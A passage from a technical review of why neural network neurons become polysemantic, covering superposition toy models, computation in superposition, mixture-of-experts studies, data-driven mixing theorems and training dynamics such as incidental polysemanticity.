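This threshold is lower when the second feature is less important. If an error on the second feature counts r times as much as one on the first, with r at most 1, dropping the second feature gives a loss of r·p(1 − p), and sharing gives a loss of (1 + r)p². Sharing therefore gives the lower loss if p is below r/(1 + 2r). For r = 0.1, this means each feature must be on less than one time in 12.

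Whether sharing a neuron helps depends on the decoder as much as on how rare the features are. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, whatever p is. The total error is therefore p(1 − p), the same as for dropping one feature, so sharing gains nothing with a linear decoder.

Elhage and colleagues also trained this two-feature model, varying the rarity of both features and the importance of the second one from 0.1 to 10. The trained networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature and sharing the dimension, because the two codes are separate solutions whose losses cross at some point, as they do in the table at p = ⅓.

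### How much room a feature takes

Three features fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is on with value 1, the decoder computes (1, −½, −½), and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer (1, 0, 0). If the first two are on with value 1, the decoder computes (½, ½, −1), so it identifies them correctly but halves their values. If all three are equally on, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none are on, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

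To measure how much of a dimension feature i receives, Elhage and colleagues used the ratio

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum now includes feature i itself. This is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, ½ for a feature in an opposite pair and ⅔ for one in the triangle. The sum over all features can't exceed m, so the dimensions act as a budget. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average stayed at ½ over a wide range of rarity, which means that most of the stored features were in opposite pairs. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved that when the features use up the whole budget, they split into groups that occupy separate, mutually perpendicular subspaces. Features then interfere only with others in their own group.

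Each feature's share of the budget can be very small, so the budget doesn't cap the number of features. The number that can be active at once is more tightly limited. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved that, for on-off features with suitably spread directions, the same decoder can identify every combination of up to about √m active features and almost every random combination of up to about m/log n. With n = 1 million features in m = 4,096 dimensions, these limits are about 64 and 300, ignoring constant factors.

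The toy model applies no nonlinearity to its hidden vector h, so rotating h and adjusting W to match leaves the output unchanged. The model therefore resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. It explains why feature directions can overlap, but it doesn't predict what any single coordinate will respond to.

### Pure and mixed neurons in the same layer

Elhage and colleagues gave the model neurons by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx) and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They trained this version with ten features and five neurons. Such small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 for each level of rarity and kept the best. With common features, each neuron represented one feature. With rarer features, polysemantic neurons appeared, at first alongside monosemantic ones and representing only a few features each. They represented more as the features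 became rarer still.

This model's weakness is that copying the input doesn't require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer. If the hidden layer has biases, the network makes them positive, which keeps the neurons out of the flat part of the ReLU, so they behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that requires the nonlinearity. Each feature now lies between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, training found exactly this solution.

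They then trained networks with 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features without sharing neurons. When features were common, each neuron again handled a single feature. When features were rare, the networks computed absolute values for more than 20 features by sharing neurons. At intermediate rarity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while many of the others had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for one or more others.

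A neuron with a primary and a secondary feature would seem to represent a single feature to anyone who looks only at its strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of how distinctive neurons are fits this pattern. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance to real language models suggestive.

They also worked out how some of the shared neurons avoid errors. In their simplified example, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but also a false 4 to B's. A second neuron fires when A is positive and pushes B's output below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. A researcher who looked only at this second neuron's inputs would see that it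 responds to A and miss that it corrects B's output.

### How many neurons a computation needs

An MLP layer has to keep features apart, as any layer that stores them does, and also compute new ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions chemistry". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on-off features. A single neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, one neuron per pair would take 499,500 monosemantic neurons.

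Their construction uses far fewer neurons when there are many features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. A neuron that reads features 3, 8, 20 and 41 therefore responds to six pairs. Averaging all the neurons that read both 3 and 8 shows whether both are on. If 8 and 20 are on instead, this neuron fires even though 3 is off, but few of the other neurons in the average read feature 20, so the average stays close to 0.

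For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error tolerance, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the features are already in superposition in the input, the required width grows roughly as the square root of their number.

The savings appear only when the number of features is enormous. With a million features there are about 500 billion pairs, and Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion. With 1,000 features the same formula gives about 97 million neurons, almost 200 times as many as using one neuron per pair. These figures leave out constant factors, but the theorem clearly doesn't explain sharing in a layer with a few thousand neurons.

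Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable. An observer can find thousands of features in an untrained layer, so finding more readable features than neurons isn't evidence that the rest of the network uses them.

Adler and Shavit (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a lower limit on width. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ chosen ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights need to hold about d′ log d′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least about √(d′ log d′). Their construction uses about √d′ · log d′ neurons, which is close to this limit, for inputs with at most two active features.

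Leaving out constants again, computing 10,000 ANDs takes at least about 360 neurons, and about 1,300 are enough. Just storing the 10,000 results would take on the order of 13 dimensions. Computing the results therefore takes much more space than storing them, but far fewer neurons than one per feature. The number of weights limits how much a layer can compute, and a layer has many more weights than neurons, so a layer that makes full use of its weights must have highly polysemantic neurons. The lower limit applies to an architecture that can handle every possible list of ANDs, and a particular list may need fewer neurons.

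### Whether training finds shared computations

These constructions show that shared computation is possible, but they don't show that gradient descent finds it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments that tested this on the simple task of computing ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 rare features with 50 neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that a trained network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it had learned to share computation. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup had also mixed a little of each feature into the targets of the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

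Also in 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it shared neurons among features, with five to seven neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron.

The exponent matters because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Four errors of ½ add up to the same loss as one error of 1 when errors are squared, but only a quarter as much when they are raised to the fourth power.

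In this task, a shortage of neurons alone didn't produce polysemantic neurons, because the network could also leave features out. But in the absolute-value task, squared error was enough to make features share neurons. So how a network responds to a shortage depends on the task and the loss, as well as on how rare the features are.

### Adding neurons without adding weights

If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, more neurons should reduce it. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. They split each neuron into several, divided its inputs among them, removed the smallest weights to stay within that limit, and continued training.

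In the main example, the network had to report whether at least one of eight clauses was true, where a clause is true if its four inputs are all on. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together and to 88.7% when the split was random. The weights also separated the clauses more cleanly. In further tests with eight clauses, the relative gain was largest for networks with the fewest neurons, as the capacity account predicts. Wider networks with the same number of non-zero weights also did better on several image classification tasks.

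Splitting adds neurons but also makes each one read fewer inputs. Two clauses can collide on a neuron only if it reads all eight of their inputs. With a random split in two, each new neuron has a 1 in 256 chance of reading all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. Much of this reduction comes from the missing connections and would not occur in a layer that was only made wider.

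The original network already had enough neurons to give each clause its own. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) detects one clause, so eight neurons are enough for eight clauses. Training failed to find this solution and left some of the clauses entangled. Similarly, Bach and Chizat's student networks with five neurons sometimes failed to learn a target made of four. Extra width can thus reduce mixing by making a good solution easier to find, even when the network already has enough neurons for every feature.

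### Mixture-of-experts models

Another test comes from mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in such models. If only the neurons that fire required computation, replacing a shared neuron with a separate one for each feature would require no extra computation, except when several of those features are on at once.

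Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy model to check this. They compared an ordinary network with 20 dimensions to networks that divided 20 dimensions among four, ten or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The ordinary network stored more features and reconstructed them more accurately, so the experts had less superposition partly because they represented fewer features. Chaudhari and colleagues call this reduced superposition greater monosemanticity, but they mean less overlap between feature directions. Their hidden layers have no nonlinearity, so the result doesn't show that features line up with neurons.

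*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used sparse probes to look for neurons in real language models that predict one of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code. Across 12 models, the best single neuron in an expert predicted the concept better than the best one in an ordinary MLP. The advantage was larger when the router picked a smaller share of the experts. For example, it was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

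Most of these comparisons matched models by the number of parameters they use per token, so the mixture-of-experts model had more neurons overall. But OLMoE-1B-7B still did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, even though both have about 7 billion parameters in total. Herbst and colleagues conclude that routing matters more than total size, which suggests that the number of neurons is not the only cause.

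Their method also favours the experts, because they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons rarely have to tell code from French, which makes a good score easier to get. As with the neuron for paper titles, a good score also doesn't rule out other meanings, so the study shows only that more concepts have a high-scoring neuron in these models.

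Whole experts may also mix unrelated features, as polysemantic neurons do. Herbst and colleagues found that a short description usually fits an entire expert, such as one that closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. But *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a typical expert handles a collection of very narrow, unrelated topics from different domains.

### Mixed neurons where there is plenty of room

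The capacity account can't explain polysemantic neurons in a layer with neurons to spare. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on data from 25 clusters, which is more than 160 neurons per cluster. Within each cluster, the target depended on a single direction of the input, and this direction was different for every cluster. They called a neuron specialised if its input weights lay almost entirely in the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its relevant direction. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if that cluster accounted for more than half of the neuron's total squared activation.

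| Activation function | Neurons in use | Specialised, of those in use | Mostly one cluster, of the specialised | Both, of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Random directions would have produced almost no specialised neurons, so training clearly separates the clusters to some extent, even though the networks are never told which cluster an example belongs to. Even with this much room, fewer than half of the neurons in use met both conditions. The gated networks used the fewest neurons and had the largest share that met both, so in this experiment using few neurons did go together with having readable ones.

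A result from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also suggests that a shortage of neurons isn't the main reason they are polysemantic. *Sparse autoencoders* normally have many more units than the layer they describe, because the layer is thought to hold more features than it has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that an autoencoder with no more units than the layer already scored much higher on monosemanticity than the layer's own neurons. Making it up to 64 times wider hardly changed the average score, though it increased the number of units with high scores. Most of the average improvement therefore came from choosing better directions, not from having more of them. The layer may still hold more features than dimensions, since an autoencoder of the same width can leave out features that don't fit.

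Mixing can also occur when there are enough neurons for every feature. Several features can end up on the same neuron because of the random starting weights, and features may share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from these other causes.

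## Data: when mixing features costs less than separating them

A layer with more neurons than it needs can still end up with mixed neurons, because mixing features is sometimes more efficient than separating them. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which this happens in a simple linear network. They depend on the training data, mainly on which extreme values of the features occur together.

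### A network that pays for activity

The network receives a list of numbers s, called sources, which play the part of features. Its neurons compute z = W_in s + b_in, and a second linear step has to recover the sources exactly from z. No activation may be negative, as after a ReLU, and there are more neurons than sources. Among all networks that meet these conditions, the theory looks for the one with the lowest value of

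average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The second term is weight decay. The first is a charge for activity, which the theorems about weight decay don't include.

Weight decay alone doesn't separate the sources into different neurons. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, if the layer encodes each source with a fixed strength, the weight cost is lowest whenever the sources have perpendicular directions in activation space. Both one neuron per source and the same code rotated by 45 degrees meet this condition, so the choice between them depends on the activity cost.

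Suppose every source has an average of zero. A neuron that carries a source needs a bias just large enough to lift its lowest value to zero. The neuron's average squared activation is then the variance of the weighted source plus the square of the bias. If two uncorrelated sources share a neuron, their variances simply add up, as they would for two separate neurons. The biases are the only difference, so the mixed neuron is cheaper if

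b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is its bias, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of two separate neurons with the same weights.

With positive weights, b depends on whether both sources reach their minimum on the same input. If they do, b = b₁ + b₂, so b² is larger than b₁² + b₂², because b₁ and b₂ are both positive. If they never do, a smaller bias may be enough. Two small datasets show the difference. In both, the sources are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1.

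| Data points (s₁, s₂) | Lowest s₁ + s₂ | b² | b₁² + b₂² | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | −2 | 4 | 2 | Separate |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mixed |

Recovering two sources takes two mixed neurons. For the second dataset, the mixed neurons (s₁ + s₂ + 1)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + 1)/√2 have a total average squared activation of 2, compared with 3 for the separate neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. For the first dataset, the mixed pair needs larger biases and has a total of 6, compared with 4 for the separate pair.

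### The exact condition

Correlated sources add a covariance term, because the variance of a sum depends on whether its parts rise and fall together. To state the general theorem, subtract the mean from each source and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Each neuron in the optimal network then carries at most one source if and only if

(min w · s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

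for every list of weights w that mixes two or more sources. The minima run over the training examples, and the covariance sum counts each pair twice. The left side is the activity cost of a mixed neuron and the right side that of the separate neurons, after removing the variances that both have in common. If a single mixture violates the inequality, the optimal network contains mixed neurons. The strength of weight decay, λ, doesn't appear in the condition at all.

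The condition can also be stated geometrically by treating each training example as a point whose coordinates are its source values. The minima and covariances define an ellipse centred on the mean. The neurons separate exactly when this ellipse fits inside the convex hull of the points, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. For both datasets in the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. It fits inside the square formed by the first four points but extends past the sides of the diamond formed by the other four. Strong correlations can turn the ellipse into an unbounded curve. No set of points can enclose such a curve, so the optimal network then always mixes.

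Separate neurons are optimal if the data contain every combination of the sources' extreme values, no matter how rarely each combination occurs or how strongly the sources are correlated. An earlier version of the theory covered only statistically independent sources.

The requirement of exact recovery therefore makes a combination that occurs once in a million examples count as much as a common one, which is hard to believe of a real network. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement for data at the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. The neurons separated the sources when the penalty on errors was high, but with a lower penalty the optimal network mixed them, which left some error.

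### Removing corners from the data

To test the theorem, Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by one point. Without that point, the ellipse no longer fitted inside the rubber band, and the optimal network switched from pure to mixed neurons. They also generated many more datasets and measured how far the most mixed neuron pointed away from the nearest source axis. The theorem correctly predicted which datasets gave pure neurons, but a standard measure of the statistical dependence between sources did not.

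They then trained networks that the theorem doesn't cover. One had 25 hidden ReLU neurons and received a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. It was trained to output two numbers from one to nine, one for which of nine regions contained the pixel and one for the pixel's position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, each neuron specialised in one of the two outputs. Without the penalties and the ReLU, the neurons mixed them.

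The researchers next changed the training data in three ways:

- They removed examples from one corner of the joint range, so that certain extreme combinations never occurred.
- They removed examples along the diagonals, starting in the middle, which left the range mostly intact.
- They duplicated examples along a diagonal, which made the two answers correlated but left every combination in the data.

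Cutting the corner mixed the neurons far more than the other changes did at a similar level of statistical dependence. Removing only one corner example had no such effect. The linear condition predicts this, because the remaining combinations of answers still enclose the ellipse. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and in an image model with six varying properties.

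A recurrent network, which updates its activations step by step, separated the effects of correlation and range more cleanly. It had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward, which could be anywhere in some rooms and was in one of two fixed places in others. Its neurons represented position and displacement separately as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them only when every room had fixed ones. Experiments on animals had found both outcomes in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, and differences in reward placement may explain why.

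These results depend on the penalty on activity. If the penalty is on absolute values instead of squares, the theory guarantees only that separate neurons do no worse than mixed ones when the range is complete. With no penalty, nothing in the linear network's objective favors separate neurons over a rotated code. The exact condition applies only to sources that are single numbers. For sources with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, Dorrell and colleagues proved that a complete range is enough for separation, but not what happens when the range is incomplete. The theory also assumes spare neurons, so it doesn't describe how features share a layer that is too narrow for them.

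### Two features that never occur together

Text features are often simply present or absent, and many exclude one another. The theorem covers this case. The following calculation applies the theorem, but Dorrell and colleagues do not report this result.

Suppose two features are each present with probability p below ½. Subtracting the mean gives each feature the value −p when absent and 1 − p when present. A neuron could add these two values, each with a weight of 1.

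If the features are independent, both are sometimes absent, so their lowest sum is −2p. Their covariance is zero. The left side of the condition is 4p² and the right side is p² + p² = 2p², so separate neurons cost less. All four combinations of present and absent features occur, so this also holds for every other mixture.

If the features never occur together, both can still be absent, so the lowest sum is still −2p. But the covariance is now −p², and it appears twice in the condition. The left side becomes 4p² − 2p² = 2p², which equals the right side, so separating the features no longer reduces activity. Counting activations directly gives the same result: a shared neuron has an activation of 1 on a fraction 2p of the inputs, and two separate neurons each have an activation of 1 on a fraction p.

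The tie holds for any pair of positive weights, but the weight penalty breaks it. This penalty is lowest when the two features' directions are perpendicular, and two directions without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron carries both features. So separation can remain optimal, but now only because of the weight penalty.

Negative weights change the result for common features. A neuron that computes 1 − f₁ − f₂ fires when neither feature is present, which happens on a fraction 1 − 2p of the inputs. When p is above ¼, this is less than 2p, the combined activity of two separate neurons, so the optimal network contains mixed neurons. At p = 0.4, the activity is 0.2 for the mixed neuron and 0.8 for two separate ones. One could also call the mixed neuron monosemantic for "neither of the two", so whether it counts as polysemantic again depends on the definition of a feature.

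### When the inputs already overlap

So far, the network has received each source as a separate number. In a transformer, an MLP block reads the sources from the residual stream, where their directions may overlap. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to overlapping directions. Its network receives x = As, where each column of A is the direction of one source, and has to reconstruct x.

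The weight penalty is no longer smallest for perpendicular codes. If two sources arrive along directions with a positive dot product, the penalty is smaller for weights that also encode them in similar directions. If the dot product is negative, the penalty is smaller for weights that encode them in more opposite directions. The optimal network can therefore mix sources that it would otherwise separate, or separate sources that it would otherwise mix. The 2026 paper gives a numerical example of each. The condition now also depends on λ.

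For the two exclusive features, even a tiny overlap between their input directions matters, because the activity penalty is the same whether the network mixes or separates them. Under the extended condition, any positive overlap makes the optimal network mix them, even when it has spare neurons. If each feature is present on less than a quarter of inputs, a small negative overlap leaves them separate. These results are also calculations from the theorem, and they assume exact reconstruction by a linear network.

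The same paper shows that penalizing activity can also increase the number of neurons per feature. A single feature may take two neurons, one that rises with it and one that falls. A feature that is never negative needs only one kind of neuron if the share of inputs on which it is zero exceeds the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square. Rare features meet this condition, so they don't need a second neuron. A feature that is either on or off meets it when it is on less than half the time, and a feature that takes a random value between 0 and 1 when it is on, as in the toy model of superposition, meets it when it is on for less than 4/7 of inputs.

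### Which features share in text

Phrases are the clearest example of exclusive features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that only one phrase of a given length can end at any token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same place. They distinguish two problems that arise when features share a neuron. If only one feature is present, later layers have to determine which one. If both are present, later layers have to distinguish two features from one at double strength. The second problem is much harder with the usual activation functions, but exclusive features never cause it.

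When a neuron's features occur in different contexts, other parts of the network can show which one is active. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The model represents elsewhere whether the text is code or a novel, and this determines which feature each neuron represents on a given token.

This fits their observation that neurons in the early layers of Pythia fire on many unrelated phrases. But it is weak evidence that exclusivity decides which features share a neuron, because all phrases of the same length exclude one another, so any group of them would have passed this test. French text and Go code also rarely occur together, yet the same study found neurons that seemed dedicated to each. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such broad features are important enough to have their own neurons. They add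 that a model may have to infer the language from many small clues. The feature would then behave more like a continuous quantity than a binary one, which would make it harder to store alongside others.

Toy models show an effect of co-occurrence more directly. Elhage and colleagues trained their compression network on some sets of features that were never on together and others that were always on together. The network tended to give mutually exclusive features overlapping directions, preferably opposite ones. It gave co-occurring features perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. When space was very limited, it kept only one direction for each co-occurring pair, representing their sum. They conclude that correlations strongly influence which features end up together, so different models might group the same features together on their polysemantic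 neurons.

But in real text, words that often occur together can also share directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

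Overlap between features helps when they tend to appear together. For example, "December" can contribute to the reconstruction of "Christmas", so the interference carries useful information. Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. If every word has its own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network that keeps only the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence has a total of about 200, though it reconstructs the words less precisely. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is why weight decay favours shared directions for related words.

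Both kinds of sharing could occur in a language model, but would look different to a researcher. A neuron that combined "December" with "Christmas" would probably look like a detector of one topic. A neuron that combines French verb forms with chemical production looks polysemantic because the two seem unrelated, and unrelated specialised features seldom occur together. However, neither toy network has a nonlinearity in its hidden layer, so these experiments are about directions, not individual neurons.

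A direct test would measure how often features on the same polysemantic neuron occur together, and compare that with the rate for equally common features on different neurons. None of these studies makes that comparison, which would require a reliable list of features. Co-occurrence interferes with the methods for finding features. In experiments on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that the units of a sparse autoencoder clearly matched single features only when co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

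A neuron that encodes one feature can also appear to encode several if the analysis leaves some features out. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded one object. When they repeated the analysis with only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both.

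## Training: how initialisation and optimisation assign features to neurons

Training can produce neurons that mix features even when a layer has spare neurons and the data favour a separate neuron for each feature. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so the result depends on the starting weights and the rule for each step.

### How two features end up on the same neuron by chance

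At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. If training enlarges the largest of these weights and shrinks the rest, the feature ends up on that neuron. Two features can have their largest weights on the same neuron, which may then end up representing both. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

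The post *Incidental polysemanticity* explains the mechanism with a toy model. The model has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n, and every training input contains exactly one feature. Feature i has a list of weights Wᵢ with one entry per neuron. When the feature is on, the hidden layer's activations are Wᵢ, and the network's output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so activations can be negative. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values.

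Leaving out constant factors, three things change the weight Wᵢₖ of feature i on neuron k:

- The term (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢₖ makes the weight grow in proportion to its size until the whole list has length 1, which gives the right output for feature i.
- The penalty pulls the weight towards zero with the constant strength λ.
- Interference pushes apart features whose lists point in similar directions. It is weak at first and matters mainly when two features compete for one neuron.

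Because each weight's growth is proportional to its size and the pull towards zero is constant, weights above the threshold θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and weights below it shrink. While the length ‖Wᵢ‖ changes slowly, θ is roughly the squared length divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a feature with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons, θ is roughly 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. The threshold rises as the smaller weights disappear, until a single weight of about 1 remains. This process takes time of order 1/λ.

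Any two features have a 1/m probability of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of these collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the other's output, and this interference drives at least one feature off the neuron. If they have opposite signs, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so sharing the neuron causes no error. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

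For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about four in a layer of 4,096. The expected number drops below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate.

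The sparsity penalty also keeps the features together afterwards. Once a feature has a single weight of about 1, the threshold is also about 1, so any small weight the feature gains on an unused neuron shrinks back to zero. Separating the features wouldn't lower the loss, because a shared neuron has the same loss as two separate ones. The penalty ensures that each feature uses one neuron, but it allows features to share that neuron. It is also the only thing in this linear hidden layer that favours the neuron axes over other directions. Lecomte wrote in a reply to a reader that the penalty was strong enough to align the features completely with the neurons.

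Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, and a simple case suggests how. Independent Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't favour the neuron axes, but other noise can. Suppose each activation is independently off by +σ or −σ with equal probability. An output that reads one neuron with a weight of 1 is always off by σ. An output that reads two neurons with weights of 1/√2 is off by 1.41σ half of the time and correct otherwise. The average squared error is the same, but a ReLU whose noiseless input is −σ removes every error of size σ and lets part of the larger positive errors through. Keeping a feature on one neuron then gives a lower loss.

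### How far the collision argument reaches

Features can share a neuron harmlessly in this model only because neurons can take negative values and the features never occur together. ReLU neurons can't output negative values, but the gated neurons in current language models can. Some of those in Llama have a separate meaning for each sign, though we can't infer from this resemblance how those meanings arose.

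The other condition is also restrictive because the network misses both features when they are on together, as with the earlier code f₁ − f₂. One reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that how often they do needs testing.

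If collisions do cause mixing in large models, a moderately wider layer won't remove them, because the width needed grows with the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues instead propose intervening during training. They would copy a shared neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. Kong and colleagues' neuron splitting is similar, and it helped even in a network that already had enough neurons.

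Chance can also determine whether a feature gets a neuron at all. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) compares wide networks with combinations of separately trained narrow ones. In a narrow network, only a few neurons respond to a given feature at the start of training, and a neuron that stops responding to it is unlikely to start again. The narrow networks lost some features during training, while the wide networks kept them all.

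### Equally good solutions with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a case in which features do occur together and the hidden neurons use ReLU. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 hidden neurons must recover them. Each feature is on for one input in 64, so an input contains eight features on average. To score a neuron, they divided its strongest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all features. They called the neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

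Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. As in the toy model of superposition, a negative bias suppresses weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. At first no neuron fired, so the gradient was zero and the network could not train. They fixed this by applying weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them towards zero until neurons started to fire. They switched off the weight decay for the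 second half of training so that the final network minimised the plain loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was comparable to that of the other networks.

A penalty on the absolute values of the activations worked about as well, although the best penalised network had a slightly higher loss. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the same kind of penalty makes mixed neurons persist. The results probably differ because sharing a neuron does more harm in Jermyn and colleagues' model. Their neurons can't use opposite signs for two features, and with eight features on at a time, features on the same neuron often interfere.

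Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the purest networks. With 64 input dimensions, 65 neurons had positive biases, compared with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Each of these neurons responds to many features, but together they compute a linear function that adjusts how confident the network is in its output.

The number of neurons still mattered, which supports the capacity account. Starting from negative biases, which produced monosemantic neurons, gave a slightly higher loss than starting from biases around zero when neurons were scarce (256 to 512 per layer), but a lower loss when the layer had more neurons than features.

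Longer training also produced more monosemantic neurons when some features were much rarer than others. Their number kept rising long after the loss seemed to have levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss.

The results were less clear when the network had to compute absolute values of the features. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but negative starting biases produced them reliably only if the biases also decayed more slowly or the learning rate was higher. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so the biases must stay negative for longer. The right settings therefore depend on the task, so it is hard to know in advance what would work for a language model.

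### Why large initial weights postpone the sparse solution

The size of the initial weights affects how much the neurons change before the network fits the data. Suppose a neuron's output is the product of two weights, and that output has to rise by 10. If both weights start at 40, raising each to 40.125 is enough, a change of 0.3%. If both start at 0.1, they have to reach about 3.2, more than thirty times their initial value.

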